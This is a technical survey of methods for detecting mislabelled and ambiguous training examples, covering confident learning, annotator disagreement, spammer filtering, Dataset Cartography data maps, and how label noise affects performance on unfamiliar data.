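The researchers also asked experts to review images from ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. The experts found problems with 41% of flagged images and 16% of a random sample of unflagged ones. Flagging is therefore a useful way to decide which images people should check first. But confident learning flagged only 11% of the images, so these rates imply that it found about a quarter of the problems.

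Expert review has limits too, because experts can disagree about which labels are wrong. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, three experts judged whether the labels of 400 medical images were wrong. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the usual cut-off of 0.667 for reliable data.

### Tests on newer models and messier labels

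Two studies from late 2026 show when the method works well. Li and colleagues compared confident learning with their own detector, which looks at how each example would change a trained model. Across 11 sets of noisy image labels, an average of 85% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. Retraining without the flagged images gave 90.3% accuracy, about the same as with their detector. In two further tests, they changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to a similar class. The share of correct flags fell to 77% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

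In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked cleanlab against a human review of all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset for sorting documents into 16 categories. The review found that 11.8% of labels in the test portion were wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach ran cleanlab with probabilities from 11 models. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of its flags were correct, but it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and it found the fewest when using the most accurate model.

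A likely reason is that the errors followed a pattern. The reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of the "letter" category, and 3,253 of them were memos. A model that trains on thousands of memos labelled "letter" can learn to repeat the mistake, and the better it learns the mistake, the less its predictions differ from the bad labels. The original dataset had no category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before anyone could call these labels wrong. Until then, at least some of the pages were arguably ambiguous.

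Neither study tested labels written by an LLM, which seem likely to have similar problems. If an LLM judge always misreads sarcasm the same way, a model trained on its labels can learn the misreading and give those labels high probabilities. For subjective labels such as emotions, *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an LLM to judge whether the given label is reasonable, so more than one label can pass.

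### Different detectors flag different examples

If detectors all found the same label errors, they should flag mostly the same examples. In a University of Washington thesis, *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, Sweeney (2021) ran three detectors on about 400,000 sentence pairs with the same three possible labels as the pairs in Kohli's test. The first detector was cleanlab. The second, from *Dataset Cartography*, flagged pairs whose given label had a very low average probability during training. The third was a majority vote among ten simple classifiers.

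| Detector | Pairs flagged | Labels judged wrong in a sample of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 24,687 | 55% |
| Dataset Cartography | 19,636 | 88% |
| Majority vote | 20,684 | 9.8% |

All three flagged 8,052 of the same pairs, about a fifth of the roughly 40,500 that at least one flagged. Cleanlab and Dataset Cartography shared 11,223 pairs, around nine times as many as two random lists of those sizes would share, so they were clearly detecting something in common. But fewer than a fifth of the 500 pairs that each ranked as most suspicious matched, and the correlation between their rankings of the shared pairs was close to zero.

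The accuracy figures are rough because one person judged every sample and the samples were drawn differently. The first two came from the detectors' top 500 pairs, and the third came from about 14,000 pairs whose labels all ten classifiers rejected. Even so, this annotator considered many labels at the top of cleanlab's list correct.

Sweeney also retrained a model without the pairs that cleanlab flagged. It scored 35.4%, close to chance for three labels, compared with 76.0% after removing the same number of pairs at random. Losing 6% of the data should not cause such a large drop, so a failed training run is a more likely explanation than the filter. Removing the pairs flagged by the other two detectors gave scores similar to random removal.

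Sweeney suggests that people inspect the pairs that several detectors flag. Deleting those pairs without inspection would amount to applying a unanimous-rejection rule to the detectors' flags. But the three detectors are not independent, because they all relied on the same language model, RoBERTa-large. All three could flag a correctly labeled pair because that model handles it badly.

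## Telling label errors from real disagreement among rejected examples

To learn what a filter removed, someone has to read some of the rejected examples. A workable procedure is to sample them from each vote pattern, have people relabel them without seeing the earlier labels and give a reason for each label, and then sort the examples by the cause of the disagreement.

### How much a sample of 100 can show

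Suppose a filter rejects 2,000 examples, and reviewers find label errors in 30 of 100 chosen at random. The standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

The true share is probably within two standard errors of the estimate, or about 21% to 39%, which means 420 to 780 errors among all the rejected examples. This range is narrow enough to show that most rejects are not errors, but too wide to compare two filters whose error shares differ by five points. Inspecting 400 examples would halve the margin. If an inspection of 100 examples found no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

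Sampling by vote pattern makes the same effort more useful. Suppose the examples already had labels, and the filter rejected any label to which at least one of three judges objected. A random sample of 100 would contain only about ten labels to which all three objected, so the developer inspects more of those and fewer of the rest:

| Judges who objected | Examples rejected | Inspected | Errors found | Plausible error rate |
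|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,400 | 40 | 4 | 4–23% |
| Two | 400 | 30 | 12 | 25–58% |
| Three | 200 | 30 | 24 | 63–90% |

Reviewers found 40 errors in 100 examples, but the sample over-represents the patterns with the highest error rates. Weighting each pattern's error rate by its share of the rejected examples gives an overall rate of 0.7 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 23%, with a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. The breakdown is more useful than this total because the developer could reasonably delete the group with an 80% error rate and restore most of the group with a 10% rate.

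### Why reasons help more than extra votes

Collecting more votes measures how annotators split more precisely, but it doesn't show why they split. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) also collected annotators' reasons. The task was natural language inference, the same kind of judgment as in Kohli's test, in which annotators decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label.

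At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and reason, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each according to the first sentence, and as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator called this a contradiction because the first sentence gives a price in cents. Two others chose "neither" because it gives only the low end of the price. In the second round, the first annotator rejected the "contradiction" label. A fifth vote could have changed the count without showing any of the annotators what they had overlooked.

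The annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 different labels, of which 129 turned out to be errors. Without those, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each. Mistakes and real disagreement often occur together, so a developer who finds one bad label on an example shouldn't conclude that the rest of the disagreement was a mistake too.

The number of errors also depends on who judges the labels. The 129 errors (15% of the 878 labels) are labels that their own annotators no longer defended. When a majority of the other three annotators decided instead, 236 labels (27%) failed. (In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the contradiction label that its own annotator had withdrawn.) This 12-point difference is larger than the sampling margin for 100 examples, so the developer should decide whose judgment counts before the inspection starts.

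To compare votes with reasons, Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors among the top 100. Random ranking would find about 15. Ranking by 100 crowdworkers' votes found 35, ranking by the four trained annotators' votes found 42, and ranking by how often fellow annotators had accepted the reasons found 47. The four annotators' reasons were therefore more useful than the crowd's votes, although training accounts for part of the improvement. The test also favours reasons somewhat, because the people who decided what counted as an error had just read them.

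GPT-4, which was also given the reasons, ranked 46 label errors in its top 100, although the rest of its ranking was weaker. An LLM might therefore help with a first pass, if people check the result.

Sorting examples by cause is much easier once reviewers have written reasons. If someone withdraws a label after reading a colleague's reason, the disagreement probably came from a slip or a hard question with one answer. A reason such as "It depends who posted this" indicates missing information. Incompatible paraphrases of the text suggest a double meaning. If reviewers agree on the meaning but differ on what is acceptable, that suggests a difference in values. Some examples will fit none of these categories, and reviewers should be able to leave them unresolved.

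### A stable split can still have one right answer

If disagreement were only random error around one right answer, a large set of ratings should form a single cluster. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 496 sentence pairs, with an average of 39 usable ratings each. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". The researchers fitted both a single bell curve and a model that allowed several clusters to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

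Most pairs showed consensus around one answer. About 20% had a substantial second cluster, and the extra clusters generally helped predict the held-out ratings. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

More context did not help either. In a separate experiment, the variance of raters' ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but fatigue alone shouldn't produce separate clusters. Reviewers should therefore look for the fact that would settle a case, since extra text may just give people more to interpret differently.

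Even when annotators persistently disagree, one side may be wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference questions that typically had only one correct label, but on which annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data using two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, partly because they had identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns. When they counted only labels that the original annotators later rejected, ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of error. A filter that enforces consensus would therefore remove many labels that their annotators would still defend on review.

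Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared answer. The test estimates how much the acceptance of reasons varies between items, between judges, and between particular pairs of people. If most of the variation is between items, some questions are hard for everyone, and clearer instructions are a sensible remedy. If much of it is between people and pairs, the task may have several coherent readings. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case.

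That conclusion is tentative because there were four annotators. The pairings include each person judging their own reasons, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people might agree because they share a bad shortcut. The judges varied most in how strict they were, so there is good reason to give each inspected example to more than one reviewer.

### Whether LLM disagreement finds the cases that divide people

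Reviewers would save time if disagreement among LLMs showed them where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the most encouraging evidence that it does. Three doctoral students and 13 LLMs applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The paper measures LLM disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering yes, so an even split scores 0.5.

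In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models' average disagreement score was 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. If two of 13 models dissented, the score would be 0.26. A group of 165 crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the LLMs.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. In one study, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then had the students and LLMs label the same texts again. Chance-corrected agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students were also the paper's authors, so familiarity with the new rules may have helped them. But familiarity can't explain why most of the recent LLMs' labels also matched the students' labels more often. Two of the weaker models did worse with the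 longer instructions.

The paper recommends first excluding LLMs that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, since their disagreement may only show that they cannot follow the instructions. It then recommends reviewing the texts on which the remaining models disagree and revising the instructions until further clarification stops helping.

Other studies find that LLMs predict the most common human label better than the spread of human opinion. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, sampling 40 answers per comment from each model. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model fine-tuned on human emotion labels reached 0.47, although it may have been trained on some of the same comments.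 Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the measure of human disagreement was noisy, which limits how high any correlation could be.

How a developer questions the model also affects how well its answers reflect human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares sampling ten answers with asking a model directly what share of people would say yes. The direct question tracked human disagreement better in 95% of comparisons, while sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. So a filter that measures agreement among sampled answers may identify the majority label well but fail to detect that many people reject it.

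Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse than comparable models on the most divisive examples. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that these models usually assumed everyone would apply the instructions the same way.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The political science paper compares averages for two groups of texts, and those averages can differ greatly even if many texts don't fit the pattern. It also measures disagreement between different models, whereas the emotion study measures the uncertainty of one model at a time. Disagreement among capable LLMs is a good way to choose which examples people should read first, but it can't replace their judgment. LLMs can be unanimous where people are divided, so reviewers should inspect some accepted examples too.

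### Noise and difficulty in the hardest examples

Most judges can get an example wrong either because its label is wrong or because it is hard, yet both kinds look like obvious candidates for removal. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RankJudge* with a synthetic test for LLM judges. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a single deliberate flaw. A judge must pick the better conversation, locate the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. They ran 21 LLM judges and used the results to rate each pair's difficulty.

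They then checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs on which the judges disagreed. They marked 17 as problematic, either because the conversations did not match the intended answer or because the flaw fitted more than one type. These 17 clustered among the hardest pairs. They removed the 17 and the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs.

Based on the audit, an estimated 14% of all 703 pairs were problematic (plausibly 9% to 21%), including about 80 that nobody had checked. The 5% cut removed only 34 pairs, so it probably missed many problematic ones. It may also have removed some that were merely hard.

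Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on equal numbers of pairs from each of three difficulty bands. On the pairs that had passed the audit, the copy trained on pairs from the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as the one trained on pairs from the hardest 20%. They take this as further evidence of label noise.

Noise could be the cause, since wrong labels teach the wrong answer. But a small model may also learn little from pairs that much larger models get wrong, even if the labels are perfect. The test probably also favoured easier training data, because removing the problematic pairs left fewer hard pairs in it. A more informative experiment would have people correct the labels in the hardest band, then compare training on the corrected pairs, the uncorrected pairs and an equal number of easy pairs. The test would include plenty of hard pairs with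 verified labels. If the corrected hard pairs worked as well as the easy ones, noise would be the likely explanation.

### Filters that remove annotators

Some developers remove suspicious annotators before they look at individual examples. This can hide disagreement from later inspection because the dissenting votes are already gone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods of finding spammers, people who click through a task without doing it properly. All three score annotators from their labels alone, largely by how closely those labels match other annotators'.

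Fleisig and colleagues used two datasets that still contained spammers' answers. One had safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them marked as spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers. On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On the safety ratings, two of the three methods helped slightly if they removed only the few lowest-scoring people. As the methods removed more people, they increasingly discarded honest annotators with unusual opinions, and the average labels drifted away from those of the honest group. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way.

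The methods struggled because they work best on spammers who answer at random. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Repeating one answer can produce high agreement with other annotators. Suppose 70% of honest annotators would answer "no" to each question in a set. Two honest annotators would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but someone who always clicks "no" would agree with an honest annotator 70% of the time. A filter based on raw agreement would rank the spammer above the honest annotators.

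The result comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels came from quality checks that could be wrong. It also doesn't rule out light filtering. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 of their 509 workers, just under 3%, for poor correlation with the others, and still found pairs with two clusters of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on agreement over contested questions, such as the time people spend on the task and their answers to a few unambiguous test questions. Developers can mix test questions like these into the second round of judging to catch careless reviewers without penalising those who hold a minority view.

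## Data maps and the evidence that unstable examples help on unfamiliar data

To find out whether a model needed the examples a filter removed, researchers have to train models on different parts of the same dataset and compare them on unfamiliar data. The best-known experiments of this kind come from *Dataset Cartography*, in which Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on a third of a dataset and beat models trained on all of it. They chose the examples on which one model's predictions changed most during training, without using human votes. The results therefore apply to agreement filters only to the extent that the examples with unstable predictions are also the ones people disagree about.

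### How a data map works

A data map places each training example on a chart according to how a model behaved while learning it. Suppose training makes $E$ passes through the dataset, and $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label after pass $e$. The vertical position is the average of these probabilities, called confidence. The horizontal position is their standard deviation, called variability:

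$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e-\hat\mu\right)^2}$$

Confidence here always refers to the label in the dataset. If the model is sure of a different answer, the example gets low confidence. Here are five invented examples from a task with two possible labels:

| Example | Probability of the given label after passes 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
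|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at once | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Never learned | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Back and forth | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Learned slowly | 0.15, 0.40, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Undecided throughout | 0.53, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues divide the map into three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". The undecided example fits none of these regions. The standard deviation does not depend on the order of the probabilities, so the high-variability region includes both examples that the model learned slowly but steadily and examples on which it went back and forth.

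An example's confidence limits its variability. Probabilities with an average of $\hat\mu$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}$, so an example with a variability of 0.4 must have a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8. The most unstable examples therefore have middling confidence.

The measurements are fairly repeatable. Across five training runs of the same model from different random starting points, each measure had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs. But the same example may fall in a different region for a different model.

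### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They trained fresh copies of the model on a third of each dataset, selecting examples by their position on the map. In WinoGrande, which has about 40,000 training examples, the model must choose which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence. The out-of-distribution test for WinoGrande was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar puzzles.

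| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most variable third | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Least confident third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most confident third | 69.4% | 83.9% |

Two of the other datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, contain sentence pairs for natural language inference. The researchers tested models trained on these pairs with NLI Diagnostics, a hand-written set that covers particular features of language. In the fourth dataset, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Its out-of-distribution test adds distracting sentences to the source documents.

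| Training dataset and out-of-distribution test | All data | Random third | Least confident third | Most variable third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

On ordinary test data for these three datasets, the most variable third came within 0.2 points of the full data.

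Some of these gains are small. WSC has 424 questions, so the 1.6-point lead over the full dataset is about seven questions. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.5 points. NLI Diagnostics has 1,105 pairs, so the leads there are about 19 and 21 pairs. Those two results share a test set, and each figure is the best of three training runs instead of the average.

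The QNLI result is firmer. Adversarial SQuAD has 5,324 test items, so a 2.2-point lead means about 117 more correct answers. This result is the main evidence that training on the most variable third beats training on the whole dataset, and the other three results also favor the most variable third.

The evidence that it beats a random third is much stronger. The gap is 5.6 points on Adversarial SQuAD, or about 300 items, and 5.4 points on WinoGrande's own 1,268 validation questions. (WinoGrande's creators had removed evaluation questions that simple classifiers could predict, which probably favours models trained on harder examples.)

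None of these experiments tested an agreement filter. A filter that rejects a fifth of a dataset keeps most of the unstable examples, whereas the most confident third of the data contains almost none of them. A model trained on that third scored 3.9 points lower on WinoGrande and 1.7 points lower on WSC than one trained on a random third. This suggests that extreme filtering can hurt performance, but it gives little idea of how much mild filtering would.

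### Models also need easy examples

The researchers also varied how many high-variability examples they used. Training worked well on the most variable 25% of WinoGrande or more, but failed on 17% or less, with models scoring at chance even after restarts. Training on random subsets of similar sizes still worked, and failed only when the subset was 1% of the data.

Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset, about 690 of its 6,900 examples, with easy-to-learn examples fixed the problem. On WinoGrande's own questions, the resulting model beat one trained on a random subset of the same size, but it did no better on WSC. Adding many more easy examples lowered accuracy again. Swayamdipta and colleagues leave open which mixture is best, and the answer probably depends on the dataset and the model.

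### Human agreement follows confidence

For agreement filters, the most important limit on these findings is that human agreement rises with confidence, and variability adds little to predicting agreement once confidence is known. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on SNLI's development set, where each pair has labels from five annotators. For each pair, they compared each annotator's label with the majority of the other four and averaged the results. The check leaves out the most contested pairs because SNLI's creators had discarded development pairs without a majority label.

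If this pattern holds elsewhere, an agreement filter will remove low-confidence examples first. High-variability examples have middling confidence, so the filter will remove them more often than easy examples, but about as often as steadier examples with the same confidence. The examples a filter rejects therefore only partly overlap with those that helped most in these experiments.

The least confident third is arguably the better guide to how much such a filter hurts performance. Training on it beat training on the full dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests, but by only two or three pairs on each NLI Diagnostics comparison and about five questions on WSC. QNLI is again the exception, with a lead of about 85 items.

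The effects of low confidence and high variability are also hard to separate, because the same examples often have both. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) mapped the inference data with a fairly strong model and found that 46.65% of the examples were in neither the least confident half nor the most variable half, so the two halves shared about 93% of their members.

### Label errors in the low-confidence region

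Low confidence can also mean that the label is wrong. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, all of them easy to learn, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier that used only confidence then identified the flipped labels perfectly in a balanced test, while one that used only variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

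They then ran the confidence-based classifier on the original datasets. It flagged 31 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, they judged 67% of the flagged examples to be "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

These figures support using confidence to decide which examples to inspect, but not deleting every example it flags, because "mislabeled or ambiguous" combines the two groups that a developer most needs to separate. The classifier also missed many of these examples. It flagged only 31 in WinoGrande, and if even a few percent of the rest have the same problems, it missed over a thousand. Removing those 31 made little difference to accuracy in a preliminary test, which is unsurprising for so few.

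### Counterexamples to shortcuts

The leading explanation for why unstable examples help on unfamiliar data involves shortcuts, which are superficial patterns that usually give the right answer in the training data. In MultiNLI, a second sentence with a word like "not" usually contradicts the first. But if the first sentence is "The stall sells only vegetables" and the second is "The stall does not sell meat", the first implies the second. The shortcut gives the wrong label for this pair, so a model has to use the meaning of both sentences to label it correctly.

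Suppose 1,000 training pairs have a negation in the second sentence, and 900 of them are contradictions. A model that always answers "contradiction" for these pairs is right 90% of the time. If a developer keeps all 100 counterexamples but only 200 of the contradictions, this shortcut is right only 67% of the time, and the model gains much more accuracy by learning a better rule. If a filter instead removes half the counterexamples from the original 1,000 pairs and keeps all the contradictions, the shortcut is right 95% of the time.

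Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, looked for such examples by training a very small model on MultiNLI. They examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high certainty. The model had answered "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the second sentence. It had answered "implies" for another 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared five or more words.

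They then trained a larger model to concentrate on the small model's mistakes. During training, they added the two models' scores together and updated only the larger one. With two possible labels, let $w$ and $m$ be the small and large models' scores for the correct label, where 0 means undecided. The size of the push that an example gives the larger model is

$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+w)}}$$

If the larger model is undecided ($m = 0$), an example that the small model confidently gets right ($w = 3$) gives a push of about 0.05. An example that the small model confidently gets wrong ($w = -3$) gives a push of about 0.95, or 20 times as much.

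Sanh and colleagues tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with many shared words. On the half where word overlap points to the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 26.7% with ordinary training to 56.4% with their method. On the half where it points to the right answer, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Accuracy also fell on the more familiar MultiNLI data, from 84.5% to 81.4%.

Counterexamples can have high variability because a capable model may learn the shortcut first, getting the vegetable stall wrong, and then learn to handle the exception in later passes. The probability of the correct label rises from low to high, as in the "learned slowly" row of the earlier table. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) offer this in *WANLI* as a possible explanation for why such examples produce more robust models.

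If the explanation is right, the effect of an agreement filter depends on whether the evaluators are people or models. People would mostly agree about the vegetable stall, so a filter based on careful human votes would keep it. LLM judges that had learned the same shortcut could unanimously reject its correct label, and confident learning could flag it if the underlying model relied on the shortcut. Filters based on models may therefore remove useful examples that few people would dispute.

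### The choice of model for the map

Du and colleagues retested data maps with DeBERTaV3-large, a stronger model than RoBERTa-large. They trained it on the most variable third of MultiNLI and tested it on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models. They also used data maps produced by other models. The last column shows the average accuracy over the test's three rounds.

| Model that drew the map | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on Adversarial NLI |
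|---|---|---|
| No map, all data | 91.2% | 49.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-large itself | 90.9% | 49.0% |
| BERT-large | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| ELECTRA-small | 90.8% | 42.6% |
| TinyBERT | 89.3% | 36.8% |

When DeBERTaV3-large was trained on a third of the data, selected with its own map, it did about as well as when trained on all of it, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues had reported an improvement. Drawing the map and then training on the selected third also took twice as much computing as training once on all the data. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the full dataset, which put the smaller selections at a disadvantage. Selecting data with a map from BERT-large raised the score by almost three points, while using maps from the two weakest models lowered it severely.

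Du and colleagues' explanation is that weak and strong models are unstable on different examples. A strong model learns easy examples almost immediately and difficult ones gradually, so the difficult ones have high variability. A weak model learns the easy examples gradually and the difficult ones not at all, so the third of the data with the highest variability is full of easy examples.

Selecting training examples with TinyBERT's map lowered accuracy by 12 points on Adversarial NLI but by less than two on MultiNLI, the in-distribution test. A developer who checked only in-distribution accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

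### Replications and extensions

In a small replication, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) trained DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on parts of SNLI. Training on the most variable third of the examples gave 88.9% accuracy on SNLI's test set, compared with 87.9% for a random third and 89.8% for all the data. The paper calls this test set out-of-distribution, but it comes from the same collection as the training data, so it is in-distribution by Swayamdipta and colleagues' definition. The result therefore supports the finding that high-variability examples are better than random ones on familiar data, but it doesn't test unfamiliar data.

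Training on the least confident third gave only 58.6% in this replication, whereas RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8%. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that mislabelled examples lowered the score, and they found some when they read the hard-to-learn group. The smaller model may also have been less able to learn from difficult examples.

İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used synthetic data free of annotators' mistakes. The models had to translate questions into database queries (the CFQ dataset) and statements into logical formulas (COGS), and the tests combined familiar parts in new ways. Since the outputs are sequences, the researchers needed a new measure of confidence. The one that worked best is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct output tokens, which is low if the model is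 badly wrong about even a few of them.

| Training data | Accuracy on CFQ | Accuracy on COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Random third | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Least confident third | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| Most variable third | 17.7% | 3.3% |

Here the least confident examples helped most, and the most variable ones did badly. With two other confidence measures, the most variable third beat a random third on COGS but did much worse than a random third on CFQ. Training on the least confident half of each dataset beat training on all of it, by about 5 points on CFQ and 11 on COGS. The COGS scores varied widely between training runs, so the exact COGS figures mean little.

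The difference may arise because low confidence indicated only difficulty in these datasets. In human-labelled data, it can also indicate a wrong label, so training on the lowest-confidence examples can teach a model wrong answers. In the RankJudge experiment, where some labels were doubtful, the hardest pairs were the worst to train on. But İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, and this could have changed which examples were useful.

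### Generating new examples from the unstable region

Liu and colleagues used a data map to decide what kind of new data to make. They started from the most variable 25% of MultiNLI examples. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly, and had GPT-3 write new pairs that followed the same pattern. One source pair relied on the inference that if 5% of parts are free of defects, 95% have defects. GPT-3 turned this into a pair about vacant and occupied seats.

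To filter for instability, they then ran saved copies of a model, one from each training pass, on every new pair and measured how much the probability of each label varied between copies. After discarding obvious failures, they kept the half with the highest variability. In effect, this used the saved copies as a panel of evaluators and favoured the examples on which their outputs varied most.

Two crowdworkers reviewed each remaining pair. If either discarded it, the researchers dropped it. If the workers chose different labels, the researchers kept the pair and picked one of the two labels at random. Requiring the workers to agree would have removed these pairs, many of which Liu and colleagues consider genuinely ambiguous. In one, the first sentence states that violent crime has dropped "by almost half", and the second states that it has not dropped by half.

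The finished dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs. RoBERTa-large did better on all eight out-of-distribution tests when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. The gain was less than two points on two fact-based tests. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on most of the tests.

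This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it can't show how much the unstable region contributed. WANLI also differs from MultiNLI in who wrote the pairs, how people reviewed them and how often each label occurs. Liu and colleagues did not test the parts separately because each variation would have required another large dataset with human labels. The most useful missing comparison would be the same pipeline started from randomly chosen examples.

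### When wrong labels hurt on unfamiliar data

The case for keeping difficult examples weakens if many of them are mislabelled. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels can harm a model's performance more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, but they found that this relationship can reverse if a model memorises wrong labels and the data also contain shortcuts.

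In one experiment, the task was to sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. The colour of each digit usually matched its label in training but was less reliable in the test. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have higher accuracy on the test when few training labels were wrong, but lower accuracy when many were. A second experiment used over 400 models trained on satellite images, with region as a shortcut to the label and a 50% chance of label noise. The same reversal appeared among models that had memorised the training labels. It did not appear when the labels were clean, or when early stopping or other limits on training prevented full memorisation.

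To memorise a wrong label, a model has to rely on details that distinguish that example from similar ones with correct labels. Those details are usually irrelevant to the task, and they may change in unfamiliar data. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Suppose a classifier puts a weight of 1 on each of $n$ irrelevant features. In the new data, each of these features shifts by an average of $\gamma$ in the harmful direction, with random spread $\sigma$. If $C$ is the largest score that the classifier gives to any example in the positive class, and $C$ is no more than $\gamma n$, then the chance that the shift reverses a positive verdict is at least

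$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{n\left(\gamma-C/n\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 10$, this minimum is about 12% for 25 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. More data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' simulations of this linear setting, adding noisy data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on unfamiliar data.

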